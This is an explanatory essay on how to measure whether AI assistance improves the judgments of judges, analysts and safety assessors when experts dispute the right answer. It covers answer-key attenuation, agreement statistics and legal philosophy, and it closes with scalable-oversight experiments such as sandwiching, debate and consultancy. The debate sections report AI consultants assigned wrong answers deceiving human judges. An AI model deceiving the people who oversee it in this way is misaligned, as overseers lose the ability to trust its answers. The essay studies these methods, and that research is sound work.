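# Measuring whether AI assistance improves expert judgment when the right answer is disputed

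## What is being measured, and what it means for correctness to be contested

Judges, policy analysts and people who assess the safety of AI systems now use AI to summarise files, draft opinions or recommend outcomes. Researchers who study AI's effects on experts use "AI assistance" to mean an AI system's output shown to a human expert who still makes the judgment. They can test whether it improves the judgment with a randomised trial, which is a well-understood method. But a trial needs a way to score the judgments, and on many questions that reach a court or a safety assessor, competent experts disagree about what deserves a high score.

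This question already matters in the courts. More than 60 percent of the US federal judges who answered a survey reported using at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). The sample was small, at 112 judges according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), and only about 22 percent used such tools weekly or daily.

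Suppose the plaintiff in a civil suit files a motion for five years of the defendant's internal emails, and the defendant replies that the search would cost more than the case is worth. Judge A reads the papers and orders the defendant to hand over all of them. Judge B, equally experienced, reads the same papers along with an AI system's summary and suggested ruling, and limits the order to one year of emails. Did the AI help Judge B make a better decision?

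The difference between the rulings is weak evidence on its own, because judges split on such motions without any AI. In *Fractured Justice*, Cox (2020) put nine simulated pretrial disputes before 61 volunteer judges and found that they usually divided on the same facts. Gender, experience and measures of ideology did not explain which way a judge ruled. Judges divide in real cases too. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports that no uniform standard governs requests to waive court fees, and that in one federal district some judges granted fewer than 20 percent of them while others granted more than 80 percent.

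### Four ways for the answer to be missing

Saying that a question has "no ground truth" can mean four different things, and a study design that works for one may be useless for another. A good way to tell the four apart is to ask what would settle the question.

Sometimes money is all it would take to establish the right answer. When the defendant in a debt suit never responds, the court can enter a default judgment for the creditor if the creditor's papers contain what the law requires. Careful readers with enough time can usually determine whether they do. Researchers can therefore score accuracy, and *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports gains in both speed and accuracy from a randomised trial. A comparable question in policy work is whether a household met the conditions for a benefit, which an audit could check. In safety assessment, it might be whether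 a piece of software has a flaw that specialists could find in a month.

Other questions have answers that become known later. A judge who releases a defendant before trial can see, some months later, whether the defendant turns up in court. A ministry's forecast of next year's unemployment can be compared with the actual figure, and an assessor's prediction that AI systems will pass some test of hacking skill by spring can be checked in spring. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk-assessment tools in criminal courts, a field they chose partly because failure to appear and later offending provide comparatively clear benchmarks.

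Waiting for the outcome does not help when the decision itself prevents it. A judge who imposes cash bail never learns what the defendant would have done after an unconditional release. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call this by its usual name, the selective labels problem. Staff on the child-maltreatment hotline described in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) face it too, because the outcome becomes visible only for the calls they pass on for investigation. A safety assessor who blocks the release of a system that looks dangerous has the same problem. There is still a fact about what would have happened, but nobody can observe it.

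The dispute over the emails is harder still. Even if both judges knew exactly what the emails contained, what the search would cost and how the case would end under either order, they could disagree about how much expense a plaintiff's interest in the evidence justifies. Correctness is contested when, as here, competent experts disagree about the right answer and no accepted procedure settles it. Legal philosophers disagree about whether such cases have a single right answer at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the soundness of a legal opinion and the size of a damages award as examples of outcomes that are intrinsically difficult to measure. In policy, two economists may agree on how many incomes a higher minimum wage would raise and how many jobs it would eliminate, but disagree about whether to adopt it.

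*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on safety assessment. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages, using the same instructions and the same rubric (a list of criteria to score separately). They agreed poorly, and least about responses on suicide and self-harm, where safety matters most. In interviews, the researchers found coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks behind the scores: one put safety first, another centred on keeping the person engaged, and another drew on the person's culture.

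Disagreement alone would not have shown this. Experts also disagree when one of them is tired or has skipped a page, but that variation is noise, which more careful work can reduce. The gaps between the psychiatrists point to a real dispute because they had a consistent direction, reaching 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and the raters could give reasons for them. Three raters are enough to show that such disputes exist, but too few to show how common they are.

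Most real questions also have both factual and contested parts. In the dispute over the emails, an AI system's summary can be plainly right or wrong about the cost of the search. A study may find a clear improvement on that part and have no way to score the rest.

### The assistance effect

Comparing Judge A with Judge B changes two things at once, the AI and the judge. Asking Judge B to decide the motion again without the AI does not help much, since Judge B now remembers the suggested ruling. Write Q(1) for the quality of a judge's ruling with AI and Q(0) for its quality without. For any one judge and any one fresh motion, researchers see only one of the two. What they can estimate is an average over many judges:

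assistance effect = average of Q(1) − average of Q(0)

Randomisation makes the estimate possible. If a coin toss decides whether each of 200 judges gets AI, any other differences between the two groups, such as in experience or temperament, will be due to chance. If rulings average 6.8 points out of 10 in the group with AI and 6.1 in the group without it, the estimated effect is 0.7 points. We cannot tell from this average whether the AI helped Judge B. The AI could also have helped most judges slightly and misled a few badly.

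Researchers can randomise cases instead of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in a county court in Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk score for a random selection of arrestees. Other experiments bring the same experts back to the same cases, which removes differences between people. But in one of the three designs that *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) draws on, radiologists got the AI only on their second review of a case, so any improvement combines the AI's help with the benefit of another look.

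The effect also depends on what the comparison group can use. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of this type and found that some studies allow the comparison group only internet search, while others give it human experts or different software. A result such as "the AI raised quality by 0.7 points" is hard to interpret unless the study states what the comparison group had, because the gain over a judge with a law library may be much larger than the gain over a judge with a good clerk.

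None of this shows how to obtain Q. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable whether or not the scores measure good judgment.

### Whether the AI is good, and whether it helps

A full comparison has three arms: the expert alone, the expert with AI, and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from an earlier experiment that show why all three matter. The entries are percentages of correct answers.

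| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, and it improved people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by 9 on the birds. But the AI would have done better alone on the hotel reviews, while on the birds the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are weak at a task are also weak at judging when to trust the AI. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, they found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The AI systems in those experiments are old by now, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over, but the distinction between improving on the person and improving on the better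 of the two still applies.

One arm therefore shows whether the AI is good, and the difference between two others shows whether it helps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain how the two answers can differ. A risk tool may predict well but no better than judges do. It may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, and even very accurate advice changes little if judges routinely disregard it.

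Accurate advice can also do harm when experts follow it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models an expert and an AI system that draw on partly the same information. An expert who forgets the overlap counts the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and becomes too sure. When the overlap is large enough, the model implies that assistance is never the best arrangement, and that either the expert or the AI should decide alone. The expert in the model is idealised, but the mechanism seems plausible for a judge whose AI summary comes from the same briefs the judge has just read.

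Where law or ethics requires a human decision, the most important comparison is between experts with AI and experts without it. Testing the AI alone is still useful, because it can show whether a disappointing result comes from poor advice or from how experts used it.

### Reference standards, proxies and agreement

To measure Q, a study needs a reference standard to treat as the right answer, which may be an outcome, an answer key or a panel's verdict. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, for instance, a radiologist scores well by coming close to the mean probability that five expert radiologists assigned to a finding. This kind of standard works less well the more the experts disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that if two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, a coin toss will always match one of them. The choice of standard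 can also determine the result. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of how specialists score sleep recordings, AI assistance produced no measurable improvement when their scoring was compared with an expert consensus, but a significant improvement when it was compared with the particular clinical standard used to train the AI.

Studies can often measure only a proxy for quality. Courts count appeals, but losing parties appeal for many reasons, including how much money they have left. Studies use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, but it also depends on where the police patrol. For this reason, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes the outcome that matters from the proxy in the data, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that in practice researchers can rarely measure the ideal outcome.

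Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent measurements agree. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Two graders who both reward long, confident prose will agree with each other but may not be measuring anything a litigant should care about. Paskov and colleagues distinguish construct validity (whether the tasks and scores correspond to the thing of interest), internal validity (whether the AI caused the difference), and external validity (whether the result would hold for other people and settings). Contested correctness mainly threatens construct validity, so even a flawlessly run experiment can leave the problem unsolved.

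Blinding means keeping people unaware of who had the AI. Experts can seldom be blinded because they know whether they are using it, and their expectations may affect how they perform. In blind grading, graders score each piece of work without knowing whether its author used AI. This protects against prejudice for or against AI, provided that the style of the text does not reveal its use.

Agreement between graders needs a correction for luck. Suppose two graders each label the same 100 rulings sound or unsound:

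| | Grader 2: sound | Grader 2: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: sound | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Grader 1: unsound | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 rulings, which looks respectable. But each grader calls 80 percent of rulings sound, so two graders who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually fill:

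κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If each grader had called half of the rulings sound, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and the same 80 matches would have produced a kappa of 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) does a related job for scores on a scale. The three measures are not interchangeable, but their values give a rough sense of how much expert agreement varies. Experts who judged whether texts were politically neutral reached an alpha of 0.72 in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). Jafari and colleagues cite kappas from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis, in field trials of the American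 psychiatric manual DSM-5. The three psychiatrists in their own study had ICCs between 0.087 and 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40, and their alpha was negative on one criterion. It is impossible to tell from a low value alone whether the grading was careless or the graders had a principled dispute, and a high value may only mean that they learned the same habits.

Researchers have studied the problem in several ways. Theory comes first, because statisticians and legal scholars have worked out how a faulty or disputed standard affects any comparison based on it. Next are tests on questions whose answer is hidden or arrives later, followed by randomised trials with blinded expert graders and studies of how far those graders can be trusted. Some experimenters randomise the content of the AI's advice, and others build measures from the judgments alone, without an answer key. Field trials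 and court records follow, then surveys of experts and affected people, and finally case reports and small studies from safety assessment.

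## Why an imperfect or disputed standard distorts the result

Suppose a study scores judges on 100 motions, each with one right answer, grant or deny. A panel of senior lawyers writes the answer key and gets 80 right. A judge who gets 75 right will probably not score 75, because the score counts every ruling that matches the key, even when the judge and the panel are both wrong.

### When the key is sometimes wrong

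Write a for the judge's accuracy and s for the accuracy of the key. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the judge is no more likely to slip on a motion the panel got wrong than on any other. The judge matches the key when both are right, which happens with probability a × s, or when both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer:

agreement = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s) = (1 − s) + (2s − 1) × a

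If the key is right 80 percent of the time (s = 0.8), a judge with accuracy a will match it at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6a. A judge who is right 75 percent of the time will match the key 65 percent of the time. If AI raises the judge's accuracy to 85 percent, the match rate rises to 71 percent, so a true gain of 10 points is measured as 6. A judge who never made a mistake would match the key only 80 percent of the time.

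Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation," and it makes trials more expensive because they need more rulings. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual significance level, researchers need about 250 separate rulings in each group with a perfect key and about 940 with this one.

If researchers know s, they can correct the measured gain by dividing it by 2s − 1. Here that gives 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. But the corrected figure depends heavily on s. The same 6 points would imply a true gain of 7.5 if the panel were right 90 percent of the time, and 15 if it were right 70 percent of the time. To estimate s, researchers have to check at least a sample of the panel's answers against a better key, which may not exist for a disputed question.

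This sort of error is still fairly benign. As long as the answer key is more accurate than chance and equally accurate for both groups, and its errors are independent of the judge's, it will on average make a helpful AI look less helpful, but it will not make a harmful one look good.

### When the expert and the key make the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors is hard to defend in practice, because the judge, the panel and the AI system may all have learned from the same textbooks. Two parties who are each right on 80 percent of motions will agree on 68 percent of them if their errors are independent (64 percent where both are right, plus 4 percent where both are wrong), but on all of them if their errors are identical.

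To see what this does to a trial, let j be the share of motions on which the judge and the key are both wrong. Then, whether or not the errors are independent:

agreement = a + s − 1 + 2j

AI assistance can change a, j or both. An extra point of accuracy adds one point to the score if j stays the same, but an extra point of j adds two. Researchers can therefore measure an improvement when the judge has become less accurate. In this invented example the key is again right on 80 motions out of 100:

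| Out of 100 motions | Judge without AI | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is right | 75 | 70 |
| Judge and key are both right | 60 | 65 |
| Judge and key are both wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Judge matches the key | 65 | 80 |

The AI has reduced the judge's correct rulings by five but raised the score by 15 points. The ten additional matches in the third row are shared errors, which count as successes because the reference standard contains the same mistakes as the assisted expert's rulings. They could arise because the AI repeats a common misreading of a statute that the panel also believes, or because panel members consulted a similar AI system when writing the key. A large language model (LLM) used to grade the work may have the same weaknesses as the model that helped write it.

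An imperfect key can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the AI is better than the panel on some points of law, and with its help the judge gets ten more rulings right, five on motions where the key is right and five where the key is wrong. The judge gains five matches with the key and loses five, so the measured effect is zero even though true accuracy has risen from 75 to 85 percent.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) offers some evidence of how much AI systems have in common. It compares several models, now old, on court cases in which the judges themselves had split. GPT-4o sided with the court's majority in 54 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 in 53 percent. If the two models had departed from the court independently, they would have agreed with each other in about half of the cases, but they agreed in 79 percent. The majority in a split case may be wrong, so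 the models were not necessarily sharing mistakes. But they shared something that the court's decisions do not explain, perhaps a preference for one type of party. If one of them had advised a judge and the other had helped to write the answer key, the judge's score would have risen whether or not the rulings got better.

### What happens when the experts split

Researchers often have no answer key except the experts' own votes. Aparna Elangovan and colleagues examine this case in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. They treat the majority vote of a group of experts as the right answer, and assume that another expert with similar training will choose it as often as the group's members did. If three out of five radiologists see an enlarged heart on an X-ray, a sixth would have a 60 percent chance of agreeing with the majority. An expert's expected accuracy therefore equals the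 share of experts in the majority.

Disagreement among the experts limits how high anyone can score. On 100 images that all split the experts three to two, a competent radiologist has less than a 2 in 100,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If nine in ten experts agree on each image, the chance is 99 percent.

Five radiologists supplied the answer key for 500 chest X-rays used to test the model, and three others read the same images. Where the five agreed, the other three matched the key 95 percent of the time on average. Where the five split three to two, they matched it 63 percent of the time. Coin tosses would match it half the time in both groups, so the three radiologists' measured advantage over chance falls from 45 percentage points to 13.

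Weak AI systems benefit from the same effect. One task was to say whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube. On the 345 images where the five radiologists agreed, Gemini 3 was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the three human readers. On the 50 images where the radiologists split three to two, the model was right 62 percent of the time and the human readers 67 percent. The model scored slightly higher than the human readers on those 50 images by F1, a common measure that combines the share of devices a reader finds with the share of reported devices that are really there. With only 50 images, chance could have affected these results. Still, anyone who tested only on disputed images could easily have concluded that the model read X-rays about as well as a radiologist.

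Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for questions with high and low agreement. I think most trials of AI assistance should do this too, though the results would need careful interpretation.

 

If the AI seems to help on motions where the panel was unanimous but not on those where it split, the AI may be worse at hard questions, or the answer key may no longer measure the help accurately. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. Panelists who agree can also all make the same error, and a trial made up entirely of disputes like the one over the emails may have no unanimous questions to report.

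### Three views of what a judge can get wrong

Treating the majority's answer as right is a convention. Legal philosophers disagree about whether disputed legal questions have right answers. If there are none, a judge's score can only measure agreement with other experts.

In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is deeply divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and very few legislators had thought about it. Dworkin argues that, even so, the case may well have a right answer.

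Dworkin mainly argues against the view that a legal claim cannot be true unless it could be proved once all the ordinary facts were known. He replies with a literary game in which players debate things about David Copperfield that Dickens never wrote. No experiment could settle these debates, but some answers make better sense of what David does in the novel, and players who disagree can still recognise a good argument on the other side. Likewise, Tom's contract is valid if the best justification of the settled law makes a better case for the contract's validity than against it. A good justification has to fit the existing law, and if two fit equally well, the better one is the one that is superior as a matter of political morality. Dworkin expects real ties to be extremely rare in a developed legal system.

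If Dworkin is right, a judge's ruling on the Sunday contract is correct or incorrect, and an AI system could make judges more accurate on such cases. But a panel's verdict is only evidence of the answer, and a lone dissenter may be right. The attenuation formula still applies, but nobody can check the value of s. Dworkin also accepts that judges have a real choice on some matters, such as whether to grant an early adjournment or where to set a sentence between a statutory minimum and maximum. The order over the emails may well be one of these matters.

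Dworkin was arguing against the legal philosophy that H. L. A. Hart set out in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart thought that the law is determinate only up to a point and that judges need discretion in hard cases, according to a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. An obituary of Dworkin in Hearsay describes this as discretion to make new law.

On Hart's view, if the statute really leaves the Sunday question open, Tom's judge can rule either way without being wrong. A grader can still mark down a ruling that misreads the statute or ignores a binding precedent, so researchers could measure how often AI prevents such errors. A grader who prefers one permissible ruling over another is judging which law would be better. In such a case, an AI system that persuades judges to strike down Sunday contracts may have an important effect, but it doesn't make their rulings more accurate.

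In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) illustrates disputes over the criterion itself with an imagined bowling championship that has no points or referees. The champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team relies on speed, and others on direction, height or spin. Each team's supporters argue that its style is what good bowling really is. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may admit that it is the "effective" champion, but the other teams' supporters do not concede that it plays best.

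Gallie calls a concept essentially contested when its proper use inevitably involves disputes about what that proper use is. The concept must express approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently. The achievement must also be open to change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. The parties must know that others contest their use of the concept and must appreciate the others' criteria to some degree. They avoid merely talking past one another because they all look back to a shared model of the achievement. Gallie's examples are art, democracy and the Christian tradition, but good judging seems to fit too, since lawyers admire many of the same great judges and disagree about what made them great.

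When the right answer is disputed, a grading panel's majority vote shows only which view has the most support among those graders. A single total score has a similar problem, because someone has to choose the weights. Suppose AI raises judges' average score for fidelity to precedent from 6 to 8 out of 10 but lowers their score for attention to the parties' circumstances from 7 to 6. With equal weights, the total rises from 6.5 to 7.0. If fidelity gets a weight of 20 percent and circumstances 80 percent, the total falls from 6.8 to 6.4. Even if every component score were accurate, graders who used these different weights would disagree about whether the AI helped. Publishing the component scores separately at least lets readers apply their own weights.

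### Federal judges and GPT-5 on the same case

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago faced this problem in *Silicon Formalism*, where they gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. According to Computertrends, a Czech technology magazine, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result 100 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the judges.

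Klerman and Spamann (2024) designed the original experiment around a fictitious car accident with links to Kansas and Nebraska. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the place of the accident. In others it sat in South Dakota, which has a much more open-ended test that favors the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. About 77 percent of the judges followed the law under the Wyoming rule, and fewer than half did under the South Dakota test. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic and found no effect.

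If correctness means applying the legal doctrine, the judges did much worse than GPT-5. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, since with 61 judges the margin of error around their 52 percent is about 12 points either way. But Klerman and Spamann (2021), in *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought*, an earlier version of the paper, report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Someone who thinks the cap is unjust might prefer those rulings.

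Take one version of the case in which the doctrine leads to a cap, and suppose for illustration that half of the judges award full compensation anyway. The percentages of good rulings would be:

| What counts as a good ruling | AI that always applies the doctrine | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the cap | 100 | 50 |
| Awarding full compensation, because the cap is unjust here | 0 | 50 |
| Either, because the judge has discretion | 100 | 100 |

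The rulings are the same in every row. The first row roughly corresponds to the published comparison. Dworkin's approach could support either of the first two rows, and Hart's could support the third if the law really leaves the matter open.

The judges would not automatically outscore GPT-5 under the second criterion, though. If they departed from the doctrine equally often in every version of the case, they would score higher on justice only if the doctrine gave the unjust result in more than half of the versions. They would have a better claim to a higher score if they departed mainly where the doctrine gave an unjust result. The evidence on this is mixed. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, found some bias towards plaintiffs, which might reflect a considered view about compensation. They also found that judges who were supposed to use the open-ended test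 tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule, which looks more like habit than a pursuit of justice. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, mentions that the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors.

Posner and Saran also tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, which each followed the law 50 percent of the time, almost the same as the judges. Few people would attribute the models' departures from the law to wise discretion. A score near 50 percent could reflect either principled departures from the law or a failure to understand it, and the researchers would need the judges' reasons to tell which explained the judges' score.

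According to Computertrends, Posner and Saran say that an open-ended legal test gives judges some freedom, and that what looks like inconsistency may be a deliberate effort to avoid morally or socially bad results rather than carelessness. They had taken a stronger line in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), where GPT-4o decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students had done the same in an earlier experiment, but experienced judges had not. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's argument that GPT must be the worse judge, unless students are better judges than professionals.

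*Silicon Formalism* uses legal doctrine as its reference standard, and this argument replaces it with the behaviour of experienced judges. If resemblance to experienced judges defines good judging, no AI system can improve on them, and an assistant that corrected a bad habit they all shared would lower their scores. Posner's question in the lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", is persuasive because most people would say no, but there are many reasons to prefer an experienced judge, and a willingness to depart from the law out of sympathy may not be one of them.

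No judge in either experiment had AI assistance, so neither experiment measures its effect. They do suggest how large an effect the choice of criterion could produce. If judges adopted GPT-5's answer every time, their score for applying the doctrine would rise by 48 points. A trial that used only this score would show a large improvement, even if every ruling the judges abandoned had been the fairer one.

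The instructions given to an AI can build in a criterion before grading begins. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against justice in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models for reasons made little difference. Newer models may balance the two better. But if an assistant behaves this way, whoever writes its instructions takes a side in the dispute, and graders who favour that side will tend to find that the assistant helps.

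## Tests on questions whose answer is hidden or arrives later

Researchers can avoid the dispute over criteria by testing AI assistance on questions that have an accepted answer. In a known-answer test, the researchers know the answer and the participants do not, so scoring is mostly counting correct answers, and the effect of assistance is unusually easy to measure. But a motion like the one over the emails has no accepted answer, so the measurement is useful for such motions only if help that works on checkable questions also works on contested ones.

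### Sandwiching

A known-answer test needs questions of the right difficulty. If participants can answer them unaided, the AI has nothing to add, and if nobody can answer them, there is no key. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where the AI's ability lies between that of the participants and that of specialists. It has three steps:

1. Choose questions that specialists answer reliably but that the participants and the AI often get wrong.
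2. Let the participants work with the AI in any way they like, without help from specialists or from anything specialists have written.
3. Score the participants' final answers against those of the specialists.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model's training data contains more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a great deal of nonsense. The test is whether people without medical training can get good advice from the model without the nonsense. Similarly, a judge reading an engineer's report is an expert in law but has to rely on someone else's engineering knowledge.

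Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave the first demonstration. They simplified the design by using published answer keys instead of live specialists and by limiting participants to chatting with the model. One group answered multiple-choice questions from practice exams in specialised subjects. Another answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The entries are percentages of correct answers.

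| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57 | 49 |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| Person with AI | 75 | 77 |
| Specialists or careful readers (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

The assistance effect was 18 points on the exams and 28 on the stories, and people with AI also beat the AI alone. But each group had only five members, and the researchers dropped one from each because that person did too well unaided to count as a non-specialist. They also told participants the right answer after every question. Judges rarely get such feedback, and it meant participants could learn which ways of using the AI worked. The model is now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

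*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a later reanalysis, found that participants who had more than one exchange with the model about a question were less likely to get it right. This suggests that scores on the exams may have improved because many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the AI's.

A rough calculation shows that this rule could account for the full gain from AI. Suppose a participant knows the answer to 43 percent of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. The expected score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57 percent, which is what people scored alone. If the participant instead accepts the AI's answer on the rest, and the AI is right on 57 percent of those questions (its score on the full set with a plain prompt), the expected score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75 percent, which is what people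 scored with AI.

The close match is partly luck, since the AI was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard. Recchia and colleagues also note that the rule does not explain the results on the stories. Still, assistance can have a large effect even if no one catches any of the AI's mistakes. The rule would help little on a contested question, where a judge cannot simply know the answer.

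### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Each AI can help expose the other's mistakes, which someone consulting a single AI would have to find alone. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer assigned by the researchers. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

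Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tried the idea first with human debaters, most of them experienced in competitive debating, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge saw a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers but could not read the story. The debaters had read it and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions and then either continue the debate or decide on an answer.

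Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, even though the average debate revealed less than 4 percent of the story. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40 percent of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage, and judges chose correctly in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating the same quotations and was bad at deceiving judges, so they were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one.

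The advantage returned with stronger AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported similar tests on the same collection of stories. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers.

The researchers also varied how persuasive the arguments were, for instance by generating up to 16 versions and letting another model pick the most convincing. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. When both sides argued well, the true answer had an advantage, perhaps because its defender could find more in the story to quote.

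*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people who had a stake in the answer, unlike those reading about an invented planet. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61 percent before and 60 after). Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy for people with mainstream views and 5 points higher for sceptics, but chance could explain the difference between the two groups. When consultants argued against a correct first answer, participants kept that answer only 49 percent of the time.

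These claims were controversial among the public, but experts had checked them against published research. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people with strong opinions on a question that has an accepted answer, which is different from helping on one that divides experts. The researchers also tested debate on climate claims, but only with AI judges.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, with no hidden source to quote. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, but consultancy did not improve it.

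The results with human judges can be set side by side. The entries in the last two columns are percentages of correct final answers.

| Who argued | What they could quote | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Story hidden from the judge | 84 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | Story hidden from the judge | 78 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Story hidden from the judge | 88 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | Scientific sources on COVID-19 | 70 | 60 |
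| Claude Opus 4.5 | No special source | 58 | 49 |

Debate beats consultancy by roughly ten points in every case except with GPT-4. But judges are most accurate when the debaters can quote a text that settles the matter, and not far above chance when they can't. The missing text may not fully explain this difference in accuracy, because the judges and the difficulty of the questions also varied.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps an AI judge assess another model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was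 no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that an objection is more useful to a judge who can verify it.

### When the AI is usually right

Consultancy is easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, observe that a debate always includes an argument for the right answer, whereas half the time a consultant assigned an answer at random argues only for the wrong one. Consultancy also differs from ordinary AI assistance, in which the assistant normally gives its own best answer. If that answer is usually right, a person can score well by always accepting it, without exercising judgment.

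This makes simple deference a demanding comparison. Let m be the AI's accuracy on questions with two options, k the share of its right answers that the person keeps, and r the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Then:

accuracy with AI = m × k + (1 − m) × r

The person beats the AI only if this exceeds m, which requires r / (1 − k) to be greater than m / (1 − m). If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, people need to correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones. If it is right 95 percent of the time, they need more than 19 times the rate. Someone who rejects one in ten of that AI's correct answers would be less accurate than the AI even if they corrected every error.

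In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered one question each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55 percent of the time before they talked to the AI and 71 percent afterwards. That is a substantial gain, but they would have scored 75 percent by always accepting the AI's answer.

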